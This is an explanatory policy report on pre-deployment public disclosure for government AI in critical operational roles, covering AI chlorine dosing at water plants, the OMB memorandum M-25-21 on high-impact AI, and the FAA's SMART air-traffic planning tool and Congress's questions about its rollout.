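# Public disclosure before governments put AI into critical operational roles

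## What counts as a critical operational role, and what disclosure means

Governments run many essential services, such as drinking water, sewage treatment, electricity, traffic signals and air traffic control. Some now use artificial intelligence (AI) to help run them, usually machine-learning software that finds patterns in years of operating records and predicts what a setting should be. An AI system has a *critical operational role* when it controls, or materially shapes, the running of a service whose failure could endanger people or stop an essential service. Software that chooses how much chlorine goes into drinking water has such a role, but a chatbot that answers questions about water bills does not, even if it is often wrong.

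*Pre-deployment disclosure* is the information an agency makes public about such a system before it affects live operations. Its contents should depend a good deal on how much the AI does by itself.

### Advisory, supervised and closed-loop use

In advisory use, the AI recommends and a person acts. At a wastewater plant in Pima County, Arizona, a model recommends chlorine doses, and operators accept or decline them. *Operators are building trust in machine learning recommendations at wastewater plants*, an article in Wastewater Digest, reports that the plant cut its disinfectant feed rates by 49% while staying within its permit. Two engineers at Jacobs, a consultancy active in this market, wrote the article, so the savings deserve some caution. Operators follow the recommendations nearly 100% of the time. The model may be very good, but if people decline almost nothing, the software is in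 practice choosing the dose, and the acceptance rate doesn't show whether anyone would catch a bad recommendation. The label "advisory" also covers tools whose advice people often decline. At a plant in Woonsocket, Rhode Island, operators at first followed only about 40% of a similar tool's recommendations.

In supervised use, the AI acts and a person can intervene. The Los Angeles County Sanitation Districts plan to try this at their Pomona plant, in a 24-month study that Water Online's *Carollo Engineers To Lead Full-Scale Application Of Machine Learning To Wastewater Disinfection* (2026) announced in August. The team will begin with *shadow running*, in which the system works on live data and engineers record its outputs without acting on them. The AI will then control doses under operator supervision. California's rules for recycled water require disinfectant concentration multiplied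 by contact time to be at least 450 milligram-minutes per litre, which 5 milligrams per litre held for 90 minutes would just meet. The plant has typically run well above that minimum, and the project aims to run closer to it, for a projected saving of $80,000 a year. This would reduce the safety margin. Whether that is wise depends on how well the model predicts, and the study has no results yet.

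In closed-loop use, the AI acts continuously and nobody approves each action. The clearest case is a drinking-water plant in Hwaseong, South Korea, owned by the public corporation K-water. The trade publication Aquatech reports that AI autonomously controls all eight of the plant's processes, including chlorine injection. The plant can treat 260,000 cubic metres a day with 25 employees, and a Tokyo Metropolitan Government document describes human involvement in its chemical dosing as "minimal". On its page *AI Water Treatment Plant*, K-water says it completed the pilot in April 2022 and planned to extend the system to 43 plants by the end of 2024.

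A system can shift from one of these arrangements to another without anyone changing the software. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reported that an IT official at the US Agriculture Department called human checks on AI "untenable" and blamed shrinking resources. If an agency describes its system as supervised and then loses the supervisors, its disclosure is out of date.

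### An invented plant

The following example is invented because real plants publish too little to serve as one. A public water utility serves 400,000 customers. Its AI reads the sensors and sets the chlorine dose every five minutes in a closed loop, or 288 times a day and 105,120 times a year. The water takes 45 minutes to travel from the dosing point to the first customer. The AI can fail by setting the dose too low, which leaves microbes alive, or too high, which can produce by-products that may cause cancer.

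Suppose a sensor drifts at noon and the AI starts to underdose. By 12:45, when the first badly treated water reaches a tap, the system has made nine more settings from the same bad readings. An operator who wanted to approve every setting would have to do it twelve times an hour, day and night, and no utility will staff that. The customers' protection comes mostly from decisions the utility makes in advance about which alarm stops the dosing, what dose the plant falls back to, and who takes over. Outsiders could also usefully read about these decisions before the launch.

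### Government as operator, regulator and funder

A government can relate to a plant like this in three ways. It is the operator if its own staff or a corporation it owns runs the service. It is the regulator if it sets the rules the operator must meet, as the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) does for drinking water. It is the funder if it lends or grants the money to build the plant. One body can be two of these at once. The US Federal Aviation Administration regulates airlines and also runs air traffic control, and its SMART tool is for air traffic control.

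The main US federal rule on the subject also separates these positions. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for federal agencies, issued *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum usually known by its number, M-25-21. The memorandum covers how agencies use AI, but not how they regulate other people's AI. It requires minimum safeguards for *high-impact AI*, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on rights, safety or critical infrastructure.

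Pre-deployment disclosure concerns government as an operator of AI, because only the operator is in a position to know, before launch, what the system will control, how it failed in tests and who will step in when it fails again. A funder knows what was in the grant application, and a regulator knows what its rules require the operator to report.

### Telling the public and telling an overseer

An agency can tell a regulator, a legislature or an auditor everything about a system without telling the public anything. Confidential reporting lets an overseer see details that would be dangerous to publish, and the overseer can often compel answers. But it works only if the overseer has the time and skill to examine the system, and it excludes anyone the agency didn't think to consult.

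*Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (Arriagada and Garrido, 2024) distinguishes proactive transparency, in which an agency publishes information without waiting for a request, from reactive transparency, in which it answers a request or a court order. Reactive transparency works poorly before launch because people have to know that a system exists before they can ask about it.

A *model card* is a short document that describes a model's purpose, how its makers tested it and where it fails. A *system card* does the same for the whole system around the model. An *impact assessment* is a structured study of a system's purpose, likely effects, risks and safeguards, made before the system is used. A *register entry* is one system's record in a public list (a register, or inventory) of the AI that government bodies use. An *independent review* is a check of the system and its paperwork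 by someone who did not build it.

M-25-21 requires some of these, but agencies don't have to publish all the ones it requires. Before deploying high-impact AI, an agency must complete an impact assessment, get comments from an internal reviewer who did not help develop it, and have a named person sign to accept the risk. It must also post a public inventory of its AI uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) extends that inventory to uses still in development or acquisition, so an entry can in principle appear before launch. If the agency's chief AI officer grants a *waiver*, which is a written decision excusing a system from a required safeguard, the agency must publish a summary of it, as far as law and policy allow. M-25-21 does not mention model cards. The closest thing is advice to document the "known capabilities and limitations" of AI that an agency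 buys.

The memorandum does not require the agency to publish the impact assessment. An agency could follow every rule and publish little more than an inventory entry, without disclosing the test results or the reviewer's doubts.

OMB's memorandum M-25-21 is firmer on coverage. AI can count as high-impact with or without human oversight, which deals sensibly with the Pima County problem, and the memorandum presumes that AI behind "safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure" qualifies. Agencies can still have trouble applying the category. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the inspector general of the Small Business Administration told the agency in September to classify its high-impact uses better. The memorandum would not apply to the invented water plant, because it binds only federal agencies.

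### How publication could make a system safer

The simplest argument for disclosure is that outsiders find errors. If the hypothetical utility publishes that it tested its AI on data from two dry years, a hydrologist at the local university can ask how the system handles floods.

Another argument is that officials prepare more carefully when they know that outsiders will read the result. An engineer who has to publish what happens when the chlorine sensor fails has to find out first. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that, for automated decisions in general, having to reveal information pushes organisations to understand and validate their own systems. Publication also fixes responsibility early, because if the document names the person who accepted the risk and the person who can switch the AI off, neither can deny having that role after an accident.

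Disclosure rules with plausible arguments behind them have sometimes had no effect. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) studied rules that make companies or agencies publish standardised information in order to reduce a particular risk. It found that the effective ones complete an "action cycle", in which people see the information, understand it and change what they do because of it, and the discloser notices the change and responds by reducing the risk. If any step fails, so does the policy. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007), an earlier study of eighteen policies, concluded that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was for.

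The invented plant seems poorly suited to the action cycle. Its customers can't switch water suppliers, and few of them could judge a dosing algorithm. The cycle would have to work through people who can understand the disclosure and act on it, such as the state's drinking-water inspector, a council member who votes on the budget, or a dialysis clinic that has to remove chlorine from its water before treating patients. Weil and colleagues allow for third parties that translate complex information or act on it politically, but warn that these groups may have their own agendas.

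Evidence from the water industry is unusually direct. Since 1998, US law has required community water systems to report their water quality to customers every year, including any violations of the limits. *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2023) compared matched systems across the country before and after the rule and found that it cut health-based violations by about 33%. The effect lasted for at least the four years observed. The paper also found no sign that utilities were simply adding more disinfectant, which would have reduced violations for microbes but increased violations for chemical by-products.

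Customers are unlikely to have caused this by switching to bottled water, because drinking takes up so little of household water, perhaps 3% on a generous estimate, that even a mass switch would barely reduce a utility's sales. Political pressure is possible, but then the effect would probably vary with the wealth or politics of the people served, and it did not. Baker and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the utilities learned something about their own plants by measuring and reporting, though the researchers had no data on internal processes to test this. Their results also suggest that whether utilities disclosed mattered more than how they did it. Two of the same researchers had earlier found a strong effect from mailing in Massachusetts. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, estimated that larger utilities there, which had to mail the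 report to every customer, cut total violations by 30% to 44%.

The best evidence favours careful preparation over outside scrutiny. If that carries over to AI, a disclosure rule is most useful when an agency can't comply by copying the supplier's brochure and has to measure something it otherwise wouldn't have.

It is uncertain whether the water reports' results would carry over to AI. The reports covered past violations of numerical limits that regulators already enforced, whereas a disclosure before launch is partly a prediction, and AI systems have few agreed measures of safety. Weil and colleagues advise governments to look for other tools when there are no agreed metrics. The evidence on water is also less clear than the headline figure implies. States passed only an estimated 76% of health-based violations on to the EPA, and Baker and colleagues could not rule out that some utilities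 timed their sampling to avoid detection. The Transparency Policy Project, which Fung, Graham and Weil directed at Harvard, judged that the reports had improved little over the years in scope, quality or use.

### The case against publishing

One objection is that detailed disclosure helps attackers, and M-25-21 lets agencies withhold AI code if sharing it would create an identifiable security risk. Another is that preparing the disclosure delays the benefits of a good system, and the memorandum tells agencies to "cut down on bureaucratic bottlenecks".

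The deepest objection to disclosure is that it can reassure people falsely. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, make this case using food labels, which advocates of AI transparency often cite as a model. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration took random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped checking labels by random sampling, and from 1998 to 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading ones. The labels still looked official even though nobody was checking them. Shen and colleagues are writing about the data companies use to train AI, not about AI in waterworks, but unchecked disclosure has the same weakness in both cases. Public registers of government AI have a related problem. Arriagada and Garrido found that most of them give too little information for a reader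 to evaluate the systems they list.

This objection is strong against vague disclosure but much weaker against disclosure that somebody can check. Suppose the invented utility publishes the sentence "operators monitor the system at all times". That could be true even if the only operator were one tired person watching forty screens at three in the morning. Suppose instead the utility publishes that if the chlorine sensor fails, the plant holds the last good dose for ten minutes, and then an operator takes over. An inspector can test that by unplugging the sensor and timing what happens.

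## The FAA's SMART tool: what was public before launch

On 21 September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began using an AI planning tool, SMART, for air traffic around Washington, D.C. Fifty days later it extended the tool to the whole country. SMART only gives advice, so it has far less power than the AI in the invented water plant. But over the autumn, members of Congress asked the FAA for much of what a pre-deployment disclosure would contain, and we can use their questions to gauge how much the public knew when the tool launched.

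### What the tool does

SMART, short for Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories, is a tool for air traffic managers. While controllers watch aircraft on their screens and keep them apart, traffic managers look further ahead and try to prevent more flights from converging on an airport or area of airspace than it can handle.

The software gathers about 200 streams of data. *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control* (Klawans, 2026) quotes an FAA release that lists weather, flight paths, traffic flow and controller staffing among them. The software then predicts where traffic will exceed capacity and recommends changes to routes or departure times. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that 50 flights are due at Dulles between five and six o'clock and a thunderstorm will cut the airport's capacity to 30. A planner who learns this at noon can delay 20 departures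 while the passengers are still in the terminal, but if the warning comes at half past four, aircraft will end up circling.

Staff at the FAA's national command center in Virginia see the tool's recommendations and pass them on to regional facilities, where controllers can follow or ignore them. The Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent agency, said the tool does not involve actively managing planes in the sky, according to an October Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *FAA asked to pause use of Washington-area flight management AI tool*.

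A bad recommendation would therefore be unlikely to put two aircraft on a collision course. The more plausible harm is indirect. Traffic management also keeps controllers from handling too many aircraft at once, so a wrong forecast could send extra flights into airspace where controllers are already stretched, and they would still have to keep those flights apart.

### From contract to launch

Few people outside the agency knew of the project until April 2026, when The Air Current, an aviation news service, reported that the FAA was "quietly developing" it. Palantir, Thales and Air Space Intelligence were competing for the work. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy had first alluded to the project in public on 17 April, saying that controllers would learn of a possible conflict an hour and a half or two hours ahead and could change a flight path slightly to avoid it.

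On 22 June, the FAA's press release *MODERN SKIES* (2026) named Air Space Intelligence as the winner of a contract for SMART and a larger system that will become the command center's new core technology. The release did not give the contract's price or duration, which Reuters reported as $875 million over 12 years. That price presumably covers both systems. SMART went into use 91 days after the announcement, although the company had begun developing its software before the announcement.

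Most of what the FAA published before the launch was about benefits. Its one-page fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, sets a goal of "zero delays at the start of the day". It describes a cloud-based "planning layer" alongside existing systems and states that controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft safely separated. The fact sheet does not cover how the tool was tested, how it can fail, or what staff should do if it stops working.

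The plan for where to start also changed. An early report, *FAA's AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September* (Daleo), cited an FAA official as saying that the first demonstration would concentrate on airspace at 24,000 feet and above. *FAA Expands On New ATC Software Deployment Details* (Broderick) said the agency would then expand as it validated the process. Instead, the tool launched in September for traffic around three airports: Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington. Reuters reported that its first task would be rescheduling flights cancelled by bad weather. This seems a sensible place to begin, because a poor suggestion about tomorrow's replacement flight does little damage. But anyone who had relied on the earlier description would have been preparing for a demonstration in high-altitude airspace.

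In June the head of Airlines for America, the airlines' trade association, praised SMART and said that airlines were "coordinating closely" with the FAA. Three days before the launch, however, Politico reported that airlines still could not get basic answers, including whether they could opt out, according to Raw Story's summary in *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed* (2026). According to an excerpt from the same Politico article, posted by LampLighter (2026) in *Inside Airlines' Panic as FAA Pushed New AI Tool*, the confusion had eased in the final week, when FAA officials described a more modest rollout. If companies that talk to the FAA every day could not find out what would happen on 21 September, passengers were even less likely to know.

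### The questions from Congress

The choice of Washington was likely to attract attention because a passenger jet and a military helicopter had collided near Reagan National in January 2025, killing 67 people. On the day SMART went live, Don Beyer, a Democratic representative from northern Virginia, called on the FAA to suspend it until it was shown to be safe.

On 9 October Beyer, Representative Ocasio-Cortez (2026) and four other House Democrats led a letter to Duffy and Bryan Bedford, the FAA's administrator. They asked for a pause, and for answers to a long list of questions by 19 October. Some questions referred to an *in-service decision*, which is the FAA's formal approval of a new system for operational use. Others referred to a *safety risk management document*, which records the hazards the agency has identified in a change, how likely and how serious each one is, and what the agency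 will do about it. The lawmakers also asked whether the department had classed SMART as high-impact AI, since OMB's memorandum lists traffic control systems among its examples.

The table sets the main questions against the June announcement and the fact sheet, and then against what officials have said since.

| What the lawmakers asked | In the FAA's announcement and fact sheet | After the launch |
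|---|---|---|
| Did the FAA make a formal in-service decision? Who made it, and on what basis? | No mention | Cannot be determined |
| Did the FAA complete and sign a safety risk management document? | No mention | Cannot be determined |
| Did anyone waive or shorten a review step to meet the launch date? | No mention | Cannot be determined |
| How accurate is SMART, including in severe weather, with degraded data or during an outage? | A list of inputs, but no test results | Not answered |
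| Is it high-impact AI? | No mention | Not answered in officials' reported remarks |
| How does it fit with existing control systems? | A planning layer alongside them | Answered in outline: no connection to the two main systems that controllers use |
| Can staff override it, and does the FAA record when they do? | Controllers stay responsible for separation | Partly answered: they may ignore its advice, but how the FAA records this is unknown |
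| What results would make the evaluation a success? | General aims, such as fewer delays and less fuel | Partly answered: some results, but no targets |

The FAA had answered the questions about who is in charge reasonably well, but almost none of the questions about evidence. The entries marked "cannot be determined" mean that an outsider can't tell whether the FAA did the safety work and kept it private or didn't do it. They don't show that the agency skipped its long-established safety process, and it may well have a signed document that it hasn't published.

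On training, the letter cited "several sources", whom it did not name, as saying that frontline safety staff learned of the rollout only days beforehand or not at all. It also raised the concern that overworked staff might rely too heavily on the software's advice, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

They asked what the FAA had done to consult the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, and whether it had met any duty to bargain with affected employees' unions. The June announcement includes statements of support from the airlines' association and the supplier's chief executive, but none from the union. The lack of a union statement is weak evidence, since agencies choose whom to quote in a press release. Controllers would have to notice a bad recommendation, but it remains unknown whether they had any say in the launch.

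On 13 October, a second group of lawmakers, 23 Democrats on the House transportation committee, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review the tool, according to Johnsson (2026), *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA's new AI-driven air traffic tool*. They wanted the GAO to examine how the FAA had managed safety risks, what measurable standards it was using and how it had planned the deployment, according to Wilkinson (2026), *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*. One of their stated fears was that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information". Chatbots are known to hallucinate, stating invented facts fluently. Whether SMART could realistically do the same depends on what kinds of model it uses, which was another unanswered question. GAO reviews usually take many months, so this one was unlikely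 to settle anything before the tool spread.

### The department's case

Duffy responded that people had misunderstood what kind of tool SMART was. On 13 October he called it essentially "dumb AI" and said that controllers would always control the airspace. He had made the same point at the launch: "This tool won't manage airspace, but it gives us better information". On this view, trained people with their own screens and procedures still make the dangerous decisions, and the software only helps them see trouble earlier.

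This argument has considerable merit. People can reject a recommended departure time, and the aircraft is usually still on the ground when the recommendation arrives. Delaying SMART's launch could also do harm. Bedford complains that no FAA facility can see the whole national airspace in a unified way, and the June announcement describes controllers working from numerous screens and spreadsheets. If SMART fixes that, every month of waiting hurts passengers and possibly safety as well.

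*The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) reports that Alaska Airlines has used the supplier's Flyways software since 2021 to suggest routes to its dispatchers. Alaska operates roughly 1,500 flights on a typical day and credits the software with saving about a million gallons of fuel a year. Its dispatchers were sceptical until they saw results. Delta and United now work with the company too. Five years of daily use at an airline is useful evidence, and it makes the letter's description of the technology as "untested" too strong.

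It is evidence about a different task, though. An airline's dispatchers plan one company's flights and largely treat everyone else's as fixed. The FAA has to balance all the companies' flights at once, and advice it sends to hundreds of flights will change the congestion the software is meant to predict. Rose reported that sceptics doubted whether the technology could scale up in this way. Tests could address that doubt, and the FAA may have run them.

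The department also promoted SMART as much more than dumb AI. Bedford called it "transformational", and in June Duffy promised to "fundamentally reshape how the airspace is managed". SMART could be both dumb AI and transformational if it starts small and grows, as the FAA said it would. But the reassurance that it is dumb AI applies to the tool as it was in September, and the contract runs for 12 years.

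The department's case only partly persuaded Beyer, who started out hostile. *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reported on 2 October that a "good conversation" with Bedford after the launch had eased some of his worries. But a week later he co-led the letter asking for a pause. In his statement, he wanted the FAA to show that the tool was safe through controllers' feedback and independently verified testing, and to communicate the findings clearly to the public.

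Bedford presumably told Beyer something informative. If it could reassure a critic in Congress, much of it could probably have gone on the fact sheet. If SMART is as limited as Duffy says, its safety assessment should also be short and easy to publish. The argument that the tool is low-risk supports keeping the disclosure brief, but the disclosure should still include the evidence.

### Nationwide after 50 days

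The lawmakers who wrote on 9 October understood that the Washington launch began a 90-day evaluation, with broader deployment to follow. A 90-day evaluation that began on 21 September would end on 20 December. On 10 November, 40 days before that date, the FAA extended SMART to the airspace of all 22 en route centers, which handle aircraft between airports.

That day the agency also published its first results. Ryan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* that, by the agency's count, SMART had contributed to 180 reroutes, which saved an average of 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That amounts to fewer than four flights a day and 30 hours of flying time saved in total. The savings are real but limited, and nobody outside the agency can tell what baseline the FAA used to calculate them. Nor can outsiders tell how many recommendations staff declined,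 so the 180 reroutes could have come from a tool whose advice is usually taken or one whose advice is usually rejected.

The figures also measure efficiency, while the questions in October were mostly about safety. They don't show whether all 180 reroutes went perfectly. Even if they did, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 60, by the standard rule of thumb that after *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by *n*. This limit also assumes that the 180 flights were a fair sample of the conditions in which SMART will be used, but they took place over seven autumn weeks around one city, with no winter storms.

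An agency can have good reasons to end a trial early, for example when the results are clearly good and the risk is low. To show this, it should publish in advance what result would justify expansion, and then publish the result. The lawmakers had asked for those benchmarks in October. Without them, the published figures are consistent with the decision of 10 November being either a careful judgment or a response to a political deadline.

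### The ground stop

The FAA stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours on the afternoon of Friday 13 November, three days after the expansion. More than 3,500 aircraft were in the air when it gave the order. Radar data and communications with aircraft had become inconsistent, although neither failed completely.

Officials blamed overloaded switches and routers in the FAA's ageing telecommunications network. Sources told CBS News that an update to the network had caused a reboot and a crash (*FAA lifts nationwide ground stop*, 2026). Ryan (2026), in *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, reported that investigators had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of interference by AI but were still investigating the underlying cause. Duffy said there was "no possible way" that SMART had affected what happened, because it has no connection to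 STARS or ERAM, the two systems that show controllers traffic near airports and between them. No evidence has emerged to contradict him, and the coincidence of dates does not show that SMART was involved.

The FAA could have avoided some suspicion by stating on the fact sheet which systems SMART can and cannot reach. The agency must have known this in September, and an auditor could have checked it beforehand. It was easy to predict that people would ask about the new AI as soon as anything in air traffic control went wrong, and this fact about its design was the best available answer. Because the fact sheet left it out, a cabinet secretary had to supply it at an evening briefing during a national disruption, when listeners had most reason to wonder whether he was being defensive.

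### The second letter and the FAA's reply

Twenty-four House Democrats, led by Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the transportation committee, wrote to the FAA again on 24 November, saying they had "yet to receive any substantive information" showing that the agency had properly validated SMART before taking it nationwide. They asked what data the FAA had used to validate the tool, and what backup would keep air traffic control running reliably if it broke down. They also mentioned the ground stop, mainly as a reason public confidence was fragile.

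They also raised reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who questioned the speed of the rollout. These are allegations, and there is no detailed public account to check them against. If true, they would matter a lot, because outsiders could see very little of SMART's testing, so the staff who worked with it were the people most likely to spot a problem. Retaliation would discourage them from reporting it.

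The lawmakers set a deadline of 30 November. The FAA declined to comment and said it would respond to them directly, according to Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*. No reply has surfaced publicly. All the House members who led the letters were Democrats, and the tool is a signature project of a Republican administration, so some of the tension on both sides is surely partisan. But the questions are ordinary, and most concern documents that the FAA either has or does not have.

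## Deciding which systems need a disclosure

The FAA has not said publicly whether it classed SMART as high-impact AI, a label that would trigger the minimum safeguards. OMB also requires agencies to answer nine extra questions about each high-impact use in their inventories, such as whether anyone tested it and whether it has a fail-safe. These questions apply only once a system is fully deployed, so the public may not get the answers before launch.

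The agency that wants to use a system also classifies it, using the test in M-25-21, which still applies. The Department of Transportation's *DOT Consolidated Super Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026), last modified in October, cites M-25-21 as a governing rule, although the department now calls AI "Super Intelligence".

### The American test, step by step

An agency first has to decide whether its software is AI. OMB counts every kind of machine learning, however simple, but excludes software that only follows rules written by people. If the hypothetical water utility set its chlorine dose with a fixed formula based on flow, that would not be AI. A formula fitted to ten years of operating records probably would be, even with only two variables. The fixed formula could make just as many people ill, so this step does little to identify dangerous systems. GAO found that agencies have also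 made mistakes at this step, listing uses in two early inventories that they later decided were not AI.

The next step is to remove national security systems, which other policies govern. Intelligence agencies are exempt from the safeguards too. The Defense Department must follow the safeguards but doesn't have to inventory its individual uses, so an army base could run its water plant with high-impact AI, follow every rule, and never appear in the public inventory. The memorandum also excludes basic and applied research, unless the aim is to build something for the agency's own use.

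The next and central question is whether the AI's output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on safety, critical infrastructure or another protected interest. This is easy to answer for a closed-loop system like the one in the invented plant, where the AI sets all 105,120 doses a year. It is much harder for advisory tools, and most of the disagreement about the memorandum concerns them.

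Finally, the agency checks a list of 15 categories that OMB presumes to be high-impact. Four of them matter most for critical operational roles:

- safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure, along with emergency services, fire and life safety systems, and traffic control and other systems that control physical transit
- physical movements of robots, vehicles or industrial equipment that could cause significant injury
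- the transport, safety, design, development or use of hazardous chemicals
- the design, construction or testing of public infrastructure that would pose a significant safety risk if it failed

A federal version of the invented plant would fall under the entry on critical infrastructure and probably the one on chemicals. But it is unclear whether the words "safety-critical functions" in the infrastructure entry apply to everything after them, or whether a traffic control system counts regardless of what it does. In May, Ogozalek and Pawlyk (2026), in *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence*, reported one participant's view that the FAA's AI project wasn't focused on "safety critical functions". The participant may not have had the memorandum in mind, and the remark supports leaving the project off the list only if those words apply to the whole entry.

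### How a listed use gets off the list

An agency can rebut the presumption. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition must put that determination in writing and notify the agency's chief AI officer, who must give it to OMB on request and can revisit it at any time. The agency must also publish a summary and the justification, as far as law and policy allow.

Suppose a federal dam operator uses AI to flag photographs of a spillway that may show cracks. An official could write that inspectors examine every photograph, flagged or not, so the flags are not a principal basis for any repair. That determination would be good if true, and an outsider could check it by asking how many photographs and inspectors there are.

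The memorandum's list covers AI "that serves as a principal basis" for an agency's decision or action, which repeats the condition in the definition. An agency could therefore argue that its tool is not a principal basis, so the presumption never arose and it has nothing to write down. OMB is very unlikely to have intended this, since the presumption would then have almost no effect, but the wording allows the argument.

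In practice, identifying the systems that need a disclosure depends a lot on the people who run them. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025) sets up a High-Impact AI Working Group and a checklist, which the department's technology office will ask for when it reviews AI purchases. But the department relies on "self-reporting" to find out which uses might qualify as high-impact, and a project owner who doesn't think of a forecasting tool as dangerous has little reason to report it.

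### What the earlier memorandum did differently

M-25-21 replaced *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), or M-24-10, which OMB's previous director issued in March 2024. M-24-10 used two categories, safety-impacting and rights-impacting, and an AI system could belong to both.

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
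| Category for dangerous systems | Safety-impacting AI | High-impact AI, which also covers effects on rights |
| What brings a listed use under the presumption | The AI controls or significantly influences the outcome | The AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action |
| Infrastructure on the list | Dams, grids, water and wastewater, nuclear reactors and traffic control, each by name | Critical infrastructure in general, and traffic control |
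| Who can take a use off the list | The chief AI officer alone, after a documented risk assessment | An appropriate official, who notifies the chief AI officer in writing |
| What OMB learns | A report within 30 days | The determination, on request |

The change in the trigger is probably the most important. Under M-24-10, a tool that significantly influenced how a dam operated was on the list by default, and the chief AI officer had to justify removing it. Its definition of safety-impacting AI also covered any output that "produces an action" that could significantly affect safety, so a closed-loop system qualified without any debate about whether its output was a principal basis for a decision.

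The newer memorandum's single category is simpler to apply than two, and "critical infrastructure" covers facilities that a list of names might miss. But merging the categories has made the public record less useful, because a reader who sees that an agency has 50 high-impact uses can't tell whether they threaten people's safety or their benefits claims.

### What agencies have classed as high-impact

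Agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025 and classed 445 of them as high-impact. Both figures appear in AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which rebuilds the inventory from OMB's own data file, and in Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reported that agencies had presumed another 110 uses to be high-impact but determined that they were not. OMB's file also lists 110 such uses, under the label "Presumed High-Impact, but Not High-impact", so anyone who searches the file for "high-impact" will count 555 by mistake.

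That is about one rebutted presumption for every four uses agencies classed as high-impact. A broad list is bound to catch some harmless tools, so the ratio doesn't prove abuse. The reasons agencies gave are more worrying. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings Institution fellow who analysed the data, told FedScoop that many agencies had said the use was not the "principal basis" for a decision, a definition she called "extremely narrow".

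Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) compared the 2025 inventory with the 2024 one, which followed the older rules. High-impact uses made up 12.3% of the 2025 total, against 16.5% for safety- and rights-impacting uses the year before. Part of the drop comes from NASA, which listed 425 mostly research uses and classed one as high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14%. Of the uses flagged in 2024 that Brookings could match to the 2025 inventory, 85% were labeled high-impact in 2025. Agencies downgraded 32 uses, including some that triage threats at FBI field offices, and upgraded eight. They justified more than half of the downgrades on "principal basis" grounds.

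So the new wording seems to have reclassified a modest number of systems, mostly into a lower category. Brookings quotes the test as "the principal basis", but the memorandum's wording is "a principal basis". The difference matters because a decision can have several principal bases, and an official who reads "the" will exclude any AI that shares the job with a person.

Very little of the high-impact list appears to involve running infrastructure. Veterans Affairs, Justice and Homeland Security account for 384 of the 445 uses. AI Analytics' breakdown by agency covers 443 and does not include the Department of Transportation, which can therefore have two at most. According to the Department of the Interior's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Case Inventory*, the department has no high-impact uses, although its Bureau of Reclamation operates dams across the West. The Tennessee Valley Authority,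 a federally owned power company, has not identified any either. TVA describes high-impact uses as those that "directly affect" rights or public safety, but OMB's definition does not include the word "directly".

Neither the breakdown nor the press accounts of the dataset identify a federal AI that controls a dam, a grid, a water plant or a traffic system. What they and the agencies' own documents do describe is mostly AI that informs people near such systems:

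- The Energy Department uses AI to report incidents around its nuclear security sites, "in place of a large team", according to FedScoop's *Energy Department offloads some emergency operations to AI* (2026). Its inventory gave no information about how it manages the risks.
- The Department of Transportation's *Part I-AI Use Case Strategic Alignment* describes a tool that forecasts unusual conditions in the national airspace a day ahead, so that managers can act on possible safety problems.
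- Veterans Affairs has a high-impact network-security tool with "Automated Enforcement" in its title, which suggests that it acts by itself, though on computers.

This doesn't settle whether infrastructure-control uses exist. The dataset has 131 entries under energy and environment and 79 under transportation, and each agency chose its own labels. Cities, states and private companies also run most American water plants and power lines, and the memorandum doesn't bind them, which makes the absence less surprising.

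### The reclassifications of spring 2026

By 3 April 2026, agencies had to put the minimum safeguards in place for high-impact AI uses or end those uses. An agency could also meet the deadline by no longer classifying a use as high-impact. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported that the Energy Department's April inventory reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses, both Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The department did not respond to a request for comment.

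The EPA similarly changed an AI records-management system from high-impact to not high-impact when it revised its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026). The agency first released the inventory on 10 February and posted the revision on 7 April, four days after the deadline. Its one remaining deployed high-impact use had not yet met all the requirements.

The new labels may well be right, although the timing looks bad. An office assistant and a filing system are unlikely to endanger anyone, and none of the three systems controlled infrastructure. But someone reading the spreadsheet can't tell whether a correction was justified or just convenient. A dated sentence explaining what had changed would have helped both agencies.

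### The European test

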